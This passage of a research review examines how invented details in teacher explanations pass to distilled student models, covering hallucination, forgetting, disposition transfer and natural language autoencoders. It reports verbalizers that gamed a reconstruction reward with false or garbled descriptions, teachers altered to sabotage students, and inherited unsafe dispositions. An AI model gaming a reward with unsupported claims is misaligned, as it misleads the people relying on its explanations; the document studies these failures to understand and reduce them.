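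On another dataset, the same kind of replacement lowered accuracy from 77% to 66%, so readers do not always ignore such errors. But the HotpotQA result shows that unchanged accuracy is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Zhang and Wu also told the model to check the explanation and judge whether the evidence supported the answer. The share of answers it judged supported fell from 100% to 66% after the replacements. This test was more sensitive to the errors, but the model still accepted many of the altered explanations.

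Readers may also rely on what they learned in training. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, a reader that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%, which means it predicted many of the classifier's mistakes without having seen the classifier's output or an explanation. Explanations usually added little to these scores.

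One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the reader has to learn what each label means. With these labels, however, an "explanation" that only named the class beat every other method in the comparison. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline, using several readers, and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

The bike-share operator faces a similar problem. A strong reader can guess that trips fell when 31 stations closed, so even a good explanation can help only a little. The operator should choose questions that the reader often gets wrong from the record alone, or withhold the record, as Lek and colleagues do with their source texts.

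### Highly rated explanations of energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations led to better decisions. A statistical model forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris, and a method called SHAP calculated how much each input had contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into prose. The team's earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026), had reported quality scores of 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for such explanations but had not measured whether they were useful.

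The same two language models acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks of forecasts. The table compares their accuracy with and without the explanations.

| Reader's task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Estimate the error, in a separate test with swapped explanations | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% if swapped) |
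| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five earlier weeks, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted inputs was unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the fall from 30% to 15% was statistically significant. The other differences could be noise, although the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the swapped test, explanations from a different week did about as well as the right ones. Readers' mean confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one from another week, so having an explanation seems to have mattered more than its content.

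To produce the corrupted forecasts, the researchers changed past electricity use to values implausible for the season. The explanations described these values and their effects as if they were normal. Checking each claim against the same inputs could have passed every sentence, even though the explanations made readers less likely to notice the problem.

In most of these tests, the readers already had the SHAP numbers, so prose that repeated them could add little. A person who struggles to interpret such numbers might benefit more. Lukassen and colleagues instead suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more than it misled the models, but they did not test this.

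The bike-share operator could run a similar test by adding a few faulty records, such as a day recorded as having zero trips because the counter failed. If readers notice the faults less often after reading the teacher's explanations, those explanations are making the data seem more reliable than it is.

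## What students learn from faulty explanations

The fine-tuning loss alone implies that a student model trained on explanations with invented mentions of rain will learn roughly how often to mention rain. The experiments below test whether real students behave this way and what else they learn.

### How often a student repeats an invention

Take all the bike-share records that look alike to the student, with similar falls in trips and similar numbers of closed stations. Suppose that 12% of their targets cite rain and that no record mentions the weather. (These figures, like the other bike-share figures below, are constructed.) If the student gives probability $q$ to citing rain, its average loss on that choice is

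$$L(q) = -0.12 \ln q - 0.88 \ln (1-q)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the minimum:

$$-\frac{0.12}{q} + \frac{0.88}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.12$$

At $q = 0.12$ the loss is about 0.37. It rises to 0.56 if the student cites rain only 1% of the time, and to 0.69 if it cites rain half the time. A student that never cited rain would have an infinite loss. Training therefore pushes the student towards citing rain 12% of the time. Because the record contains nothing about the weather, that rate is the same on wet and dry days.

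The rate can differ between kinds of record. Suppose a fifth of the records show no cause for the fall, and the teacher cites rain in 50% of those and in 2.5% of the rest. The overall rate is still 12%, but the student can tell the two groups apart and learns a separate rate for each. It will then invent rain in half of the cases where it should write that the record shows no cause, and an operator who looked only at the overall rate would miss this.

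If 30% of the target explanations for similar records vaguely blame "various external factors", the loss is lowest when the student does so 30% of the time. In practice, a small student may do it more often, because a sentence that is the same for every record is probably easier to learn than a sound explanation, which requires finding and copying the right number.

Real students don't reach the exact minimum. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that training a student on a teacher's output introduces systematic distortions of its own, so the student's uncertainty can differ from the teacher's. Training pushes the student toward 12%, but the measured rate could be higher or lower.

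### True details that the student cannot see

The derivation never used the fact that the rain was invented. Suppose the operator gives the teacher accurate weather reports but leaves them out of the student's input. It rained on 12% of days, and the teacher cites rain on exactly those days. If nothing in the record hints at the weather, the student learns to cite rain on a random 12% of days:

| | Teacher's targets | Student's explanations |
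|---|---|---|
| Days on which the text cites rain | 12% | 12% |
| Rain claims that are true | 100% | 12% |
| Rainy days on which the text cites rain | 100% | 12% |

Every target was true, yet 88% of the student's rain claims are false, which is why the standard counts such details as invented.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result. Let $z$ be what the student sees, $R$ the teacher-only information and $q(\cdot \mid z, R)$ the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $A$. The student's best possible probability for a token $a$ is the teacher's, averaged over every value $r$ that $R$ might have had:

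$$p_{\text{best}}(a \mid z) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid z)\, q(a \mid z, r)$$

The remaining gap between teacher and student is the mutual information $I(A; R \mid Z = z)$, which measures how much the hidden information reveals about the next token. In the weather example it is 0.37, the same as the minimum loss above. More training cannot reduce it, because the student would need the weather report to do better.

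Hossain and colleagues derived this for on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt at a problem. A copy of the same model, which also sees a reference solution, then gives its probabilities for each token, and the student trains to match them. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem with this method. Some students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" at test time, even though they saw only the question.

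Du and colleagues gave the teacher a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems. Given only the question, the teacher solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems in at least one of eight attempts. With any of these additions, it solved between 95.9% and 99.4%. The students trained by these teachers scored 56% to 63% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 66% for the untrained model. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop in score is weak evidence. The students' references to a missing solution are better evidence, since it is hard to see where else they could have learned to make them.

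In a further test, the teacher received a private diagram of the solution and continued for up to 16 tokens from places where it strongly disagreed with the student. The continuations contained 507 explicit references to the private diagram and only 64 recognisable corrections.

Hossain and colleagues found that the hidden solution mattered mostly when the student was already going wrong. They cut off a small student's attempts partway and let either the student or the informed teacher finish them. When the original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. When it had succeeded, the teacher was right 99% of the time and the student 95%. Training only on successful attempts raised the Competition mathematics score of the largest of their three students by an extra 3 points. This supports the idea that a teacher is most useful where the student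 could have reached the same conclusion, though the experiment measured right answers, not invented details.

*DAPD* (2026) uses the term "privilege illusion" for a related fault, in which a student makes confident predictions without the information to support them. In the paper's test, the teacher stayed the same, but the student could also see a completed answer, the one it was predicting. The fault became less common and performance held up, so the paper attributes the fault to the mismatch in information between teacher and student, not only to the teacher's quality.

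Some teacher-only information is harmless. A critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), proposes that teacher-only information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees, and harmful if the student must presuppose or memorise it. By this test, the operator can show the teacher a handbook page on how closures reduce trips, which a student can work out from the record, but not a rainfall figure, which it can't. The criterion also fits Anthropic's experiment, in which hidden instructions to discuss ethics improved the targets. Claude could discuss the ethics of a scenario without having seen the instructions.

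### Why a test can miss the habit

Developers often test a model by having it choose the most likely token at every step, which gives the same output each time. This can hide rare behavior. A student that gives 12% probability to "rain" and 88% to "31 stations" will never mention rain in such a test. If the operator deploys it with random sampling, about 1,200 of every 10,000 explanations will cite rain.

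The same setting can also exaggerate a habit. Suppose 30% of the targets begin with "Rain", and the other 70% give the sound explanation in three wordings that open differently, used in 25%, 25% and 20% of the targets. "Rain" is the likeliest opening, so the student will produce it every time, even though most targets were sound. Once it has begun a sentence about a weather report, it will also produce the likeliest figure. If 22 mm was the most common figure in the targets, every day in the output may have 22 mm of rain.

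### Habits, false facts and forgotten facts

Faulty targets can do harm in three ways, and an experiment that finds one of them may say little about the others.

| Harm | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| The student copies a habit of adding detail | It cites a weather report for a new record that has no weather data |
| It absorbs a false fact | Many targets state that the city bans cycling in heavy rain, and the student later repeats this when someone asks about local rules |
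| It loses a fact it already knew | It could name the country a city is in before training, and now gets it wrong |

If explanations contain a different invented rainfall figure for each day, the student model mainly learns to invent figures, because each one appears only a few times and nothing in the data leads the model to produce it elsewhere. The model is much more likely to learn a specific false statement if it is repeated in hundreds of training targets.

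### Habits of padding and guessing

Students can learn to invent details even from accurate text. In the best-known demonstration, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on LIMA, a set of 1,000 long, detailed answers that came largely from community question-and-answer forums. The people who wrote the answers knew their subjects. The models learned to write at the same length whether or not they had enough correct information to do so, and they often started with correct facts and then made up more to fill the space.

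The researchers then had GPT-4 cut extraneous information from the training answers. A model trained on the shortened answers hallucinated less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, although its answers had less depth. Since the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that length was part of the problem. It suggests that the operator should not ask for 150-word explanations of records that contain only enough information for 30.

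Ghosh and colleagues also tried to find where the made-up material came from. Four expert raters examined 1,000 hallucinated phrases from models in which training had updated every parameter, and traced 87% of them to the tuning data. In one case, a question about the largest and shortest words in English produced an answer with material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The raters traced only 13.9% of 500 phrases to the data for models tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

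The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks. The raters looked for training examples about similar concepts, and Ghosh and colleagues admit that such links are hard to establish, by hand or automatically. A keyword from the hallucinated answer appeared in the supposed source only 61.6% of the time. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and check whether the phrase disappeared.

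Another early study looked at guessing. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, asked two Llama models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, a set of trivia questions. They built a training set from each model's answers, keeping the correct ones and replacing every wrong one with "I don't know". They then trained the 7-billion model on each set in turn and tested it on 17,524 new questions. These are averages over the five training lengths they tried:

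| Source of the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13-billion model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi report a 125% increase in wrong answers, averaged over the percentage increases at each training length. The table shows a more balanced result. With the larger model's answers, the student attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right. If each error lost one point, the two versions would have the same score.

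The researchers think the student learned to guess because the larger model's answers included facts the student did not know. That is plausible, but the larger model also knew more, so its answers included "I don't know" less often. A student that copied this pattern would also have guessed more often. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one pair of models and one dataset. Still, every answer in both training sets was either correct or an admission of ignorance, so checking the answers for accuracy would not have prevented the extra errors.

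*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) suggests how the two explanations might fit together. It found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the targets attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. A model trained on confident targets for those examples gives confident answers, while one trained on "I don't know" is more likely to abstain. In the bike-share set, the records without a visible cause are therefore especially important, because their targets probably determine what the student writes in unfamiliar cases.

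### Habits that survive a correct answer

A teacher model's accuracy is a poor predictor of what its student will learn. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) built teachers that students could not learn from. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to keep its performance while moving its probabilities away from those of a much smaller model. The altered teacher scored 79.1% on commonsense questions, slightly above the original's 78.6%. A student trained to match the altered teacher's probabilities fell from 68.9% to 27.6%.

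Many of the failed students' answers were fluent, confident and wrong. Zhan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing and that the student inherited this overconfidence. They found the pattern by reading failures from teachers they had deliberately made harmful, so it is poor evidence about how often an ordinary teacher passes on overconfidence.

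One study tested unaltered teachers by comparing a student's correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem and checking which better fitted the teacher's probabilities. On difficult knowledge questions, Qwen teachers favoured the wrong attempt for 60% to 66% of prompts. In mathematics, Gemma and Qwen teachers did so for 22% to 39% of prompts. A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities can therefore be pushed towards an error even when the teacher would usually answer correctly.

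*Imprinting* is the best-controlled study of how students pick up habits from a teacher's correct answers. Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite dispositions. In scenarios where a business goal conflicted with human safety, one avoided the harmful option 56% of the time and the other 25%. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly and trained students with different base models on the answers.

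The students picked up their teachers' dispositions as well as the science. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other teacher. A Granite student did so in 52% and 28%. None of the training answers included a harmful request or a refusal.

Tang and Yen then looked for the tokens that caused the difference between students. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the difference between the Granite students from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the difference. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove it.

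The matched questions, opposite teachers and random control make this a strong design, but the effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher and almost absent in one of that teacher's three students. The study also concerns a disposition towards risk, not a tendency to invent details. A detector can find an invented rainfall figure because it is visible in the text, but the teacher's remaining text might still carry the tendency to invent. Tang and Yen's result is therefore a reason to check whether the student still invents details after the operator has removed the visible ones.

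### Made-up facts that students absorb

Models can learn made-up facts thoroughly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) combined parts of real place names to create fictional ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. They assigned each a real country and trained a model on between 1,000 and 1 million of these facts. The model learned every fact, whatever the size of the dataset.

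In the team's experiments with real facts, the model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data and picked up most of the unfamiliar facts later. A short training run may therefore teach the student to cite weather reports without memorizing many particular reports. This is an inference from short factual answers, and the student may learn false statements inside longer explanations differently.

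### Known facts that students lose

Training a model on new facts can also damage its recall of old ones, even when the new facts are true. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Such errors differ from the invented details in the bike-share explanations and need a different kind of test.

The researchers asked a model questions based on Wikipedia, such as what a country's capital is. They asked each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held back other known facts to test for forgetting. Most of the reported results come from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and models with 7 and 8 billion showed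 the same trends.

Accuracy on the held-back facts rose to 93% as the model learned the format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed stable, which is good evidence that the unknown facts caused the drop.

One remedy is to update only part of the model. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts.

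| Parameters that training updated | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on held-back known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Attention-only training kept the model from forgetting old facts by preventing it from learning new ones. This may help a student that only has to explain records, since the record should contain everything it needs. But the model still learned the task format, so a student trained this way would probably copy a habit of citing rain.

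The other remedy lets the model learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues call it self-distillation, though it has no privileged teacher like the one in the methods above. They train for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy of the model, and then continue on all the data with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this term, accuracy on the held-back facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 percentage points). That limits the method's value for faulty explanations, because the student can presumably still learn false facts.

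Both remedies worked on more realistic data. The team trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. A judge model rated the quality of the trained model's responses, and a separate test covered factual questions.

| Training | Responses the judge preferred | Final accuracy on held-back facts | Fall from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
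| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

The 7.4-point fall overstates the practical damage, because accuracy first rose during training. Compared with the untrained model, standard training lost 2.6 points.

### Why similar names cause more forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might be learning to answer even when it doesn't know, it might be running out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things. To compare these explanations, they trained models on the fictional places and on random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", with the same countries as answers.

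With a million new facts, the fictional names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. The random identifiers reduced it by no more than 4 points at any scale, although the model learned them just as completely. A lack of room or a general habit of answering should have caused similar damage in both cases. The team then made two intermediate versions by mixing parts of random identifiers into the fictional names. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for the full fictional names. The losses were larger for names whose internal representations in the model were more similar to those of real cities.

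They explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each name as a vector. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two vectors. If $M$ new facts have overlaps $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_M$ with a known name, the risk of forgetting that name's fact grows with

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j^2$$

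Many new facts that overlap little can therefore do less harm than a few that overlap heavily. The model of memory is simplified and predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

The experiments are strong, but the new facts were short answers or place–country pairs, and the team did not test invented explanations. If the same mechanism applies, invented claims about real streets and companies would do more damage than invented claims about station numbers. The experiments also do not rule out a habit of guessing on unfamiliar questions, which Wee and Baghdadi measured, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model used to get right.

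In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used training data that is closer to explanations. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and first taught a small model some of these biographies. Some of the later training targets included a short chain of reasoning, such as "Darreus Hsiao's major is Dentistry. Dentistry belongs to Medicine." When the people in one reasoning task were new to the model, its accuracy fell on that task, on other reasoning tasks and on simple factual questions.

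In tests with short factual answers, forgetting was worst when every example of one kind of fact was new to the model, even if there were few such examples. Keeping some familiar examples of the same kind reduced forgetting, as did adding a few familiar facts near the end of training. The rainfall figures in the bike-share set would be an entirely unfamiliar kind of fact, since the student has no basis for any of them.

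Dang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to weaker attention to the names in a question. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model forgot just as much when its attention layers were frozen, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But attention can still shift when the information reaching those layers changes, so both accounts may be partly right.

### Students that drop some of the teacher's errors

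Student models sometimes leave out details that their teacher invented. Zhang (2025), in *The Oracle and The Prism*, had an 11-billion-parameter model explain film and business recommendations, then trained a 140-million-parameter student on the results. Thirty graduate students rated how well the explanations were grounded in each user's history. For films, the student model scored 4.12 out of 5 and the teacher 2.92. The teacher's explanations included false claims, such as that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz*, and the student model's explanations often omitted such claims.

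Zhang hypothesizes that a small model lacks the capacity to copy everything, so it learns the common patterns and treats extreme errors as outliers. That could be right, but Zhang did not test it by varying the student's size. Another possible explanation is that the student tends to output the most likely tokens, since each strange claim about a film is rare while "because it's a comedy" is common.

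The student may also have become vaguer. One of its explanations was "I think you'll like this movie because it's a comedy", which gives a reader little to object to and would fit thousands of recommendations. It still invented details, describing *Seven Samurai*, a randomly chosen recommendation, as "a comedy about sex and relationships". Readers preferred its explanations in the ratings, but a count of unsupported claims and a test for vagueness would show whether it had become vaguer while inventing fewer details.

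Research on translation suggests that the teacher's quality matters. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained students on several teacher translations of each sentence instead of one. This reduced hallucinations for most language pairs but increased them for English to Bambara, where the teacher was especially poor. Using several translations may cancel out random errors, but it won't remove mistakes the teacher makes repeatedly.

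Faulty explanations may also do little harm to a student's answers. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Training on ratings with explanations beat training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and task. The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words and measured the error in the naturalness ratings. These are the results for film dialogue:

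| Text that accompanied the rating in training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0192 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0194 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0172 |
| Real explanations | 0.0138 |

Real explanations helped most, but jumbled words from them helped too. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as noise that makes the model less likely to memorise the ratings. The comparison across many datasets is thorough, although other language models produced the ratings used as correct answers.

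The study did not check whether the student's explanations were true. Text that explained nothing also improved the ratings, so better ratings are a poor sign of better explanations. A student could learn to predict the size of a fall in bike trips more accurately while still blaming it on rain. Shah and colleagues also found that explanations of 25 to 50 words gave most of the benefit, so a developer who wants only better ratings has little reason to train on longer ones.

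## A measured case: explanations of a model's internal activations

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that trains one model to describe another model's internal state in words. The describing model first learns to imitate descriptions written by a teacher, then trains with reinforcement learning. Several teams have since counted false or unsupported claims at both stages, so we can estimate how many come from imitation and how many from reinforcement learning.

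### From activation to text and back

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation contains information about the text so far and what may come next, but a person can't read it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models, together called a natural language autoencoder, to make activations readable. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to predict the original activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers.

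Let $h$ be the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstructor's prediction. The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

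Training has three steps:

1. **Teacher descriptions.** Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point. It described the four or five features that a language model would most need in order to predict what came next. The prompt invited it to include specific examples from the text.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The verbalizer learned to write Claude's description from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to predict that activation from Claude's description. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
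3. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer wrote new descriptions and earned a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's prediction came to the real activation. The reconstructor kept training on the same descriptions. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the teacher's descriptions, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore kept the first two steps and added a penalty for drifting too far from the style learned in them.

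Here the verbalizer is the student, and only the teacher, Claude, sees the snippet. If Claude's description includes a name that the activation does not contain, the verbalizer learns to guess a name, as the student in the bike-share example learned to guess rain.

### Why the researchers expected less invention

The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

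The details are much less reliable. One description of a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method, uses this as its example of a hallucination and advises reading descriptions for their themes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether true claims contributed more to reconstruction than false ones. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. More training should therefore have favoured true claims over false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

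The deletion test compares including each claim with leaving it out, which may explain the result. Suppose an activation shows that a text is about a Korean dynasty but not which king it mentions. The verbalizer can't reliably name the right king, but naming another king of that dynasty may still score higher than naming none.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more broadly, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can identify an activation while containing a false claim about it, and that identification is all the reward requires. They think the deletion test measured how close each claim was to the text's subject, and that true claims did better because they are usually the closest. This explanation fits the order of the results, but the test can't separate the effect of truth from that of closeness.

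### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A DeepSeek model read each description without the source text and chose the text's true continuation from ten candidates. In a separate test, it compared the description with the source text to measure assertion risk, the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted.

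| Model whose activations were described | Assertion risk | Share of tokens in unsupported or contradicted claims | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

Random choice would find the true continuation 10% of the time, so the descriptions held enough information to identify it almost every time, even though most of their assessed claims were unsupported. This is a little less surprising because the assertion risk leaves out predictions about what comes next. Those predictions could be accurate and help the reader choose even when the claims about earlier text were wrong.

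The rates are also a poor guide to what to expect in ordinary explanations, because a verbalizer has to describe a text it never sees, whereas the bike-share student is given the whole record.

Lek and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Assertion risk and writing defects both rose as reconstruction improved. An index that averaged the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

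The descriptions also became more specific to each text. Hard-negative separation, which compares a reader's answers given the right description with its answers given the description of a very similar text, rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

Most of that increase came from the wrong description misleading the reader more. This is still a sign that the descriptions contain specific information, because a description that fits its own text closely will point to the wrong answer for a similar text. The benefit from the right description grew by a smaller amount, from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. The reader began at 50% on each two-way question, so these gains are equivalent to the right description raising its probability for the correct answer to about 60–67% before the increase and about 68–82% after it.

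The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes invention. Both rose over the same training run, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two have to rise together.

### Separating the teacher's descriptions from the reward

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed only the teacher's descriptions. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary descriptions by Claude. For another, they told Claude to identify the important features of each snippet and then write something related but completely false.

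One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. In its false description, Claude placed their origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of four required materials, including scissors and plastic. But it correctly gave "wheat" as the snippet's last word.

Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims in the trained verbalizers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text.

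| | Ordinary teacher descriptions | False teacher descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Both autoencoders reconstructed activations about equally well, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. A developer who looked only at the final FVE could not have known that one teacher had produced false explanations.

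The table also shows that most of the false claims appeared before the reconstruction reward had any effect. In the ordinary run, 79% of claims were already implausible after the verbalizer had only imitated Claude, and reinforcement learning added about 13 percentage points. Zhang and Turner did not report how accurate Claude's ordinary descriptions were, but Claude could read the snippets, so probably far fewer than 79% of its claims were false. The verbalizer more likely made false claims because it was imitating details it could not see.

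The teacher's influence also persisted after reinforcement learning. Both verbalizers had trained on the same reward, but the one with the ordinary teacher made plausible claims roughly 11 times as often as the other.

Two further tests show what the reward does remove. In the first, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every teacher description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the sentence vanished within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200.

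A sentence repeated in every description gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation and uses up part of a 150-token limit, so training with the reward removed irrelevant material efficiently. An invented detail that changes with the text can help the reconstructor, so the reward doesn't discourage it in the same way.

These experiments used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's configuration, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Zhang and Turner note that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either of theirs, which is further evidence that reconstruction is a poor measure of whether explanations are true.

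### How a false detail carries information

The invented rainfall figures in the bike-share case helped a reader because they changed with the size of the fall, and a false name can help in the same way. Suppose a text is equally likely to concern any of eight dynasties, and the verbalizer always names a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. A reader who knows this pattern can identify the dynasty with certainty, so the probability they assign to it rises from 1/8 to 1, a gain of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats. Naming the dynasty itself would be true and produce the same gain, so a reward for identifying the dynasty would not favor the true statement over the false one.

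Lek and colleagues report an example in which the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are false and contradict one another. But a reader can still learn from the description that the text reveals somebody's real name, and "Gellell" and "Ellzell" somewhat resemble "Grizzell". The verbalizer may have recovered part of the spelling and guessed the rest.

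*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post, tested how much such details matter to the reconstructor. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Swapping the specifics for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The post concludes that false details carry most of the information. This is plausible, but the post did not test true and false specifics separately, so the true 10% could account for much of the loss.

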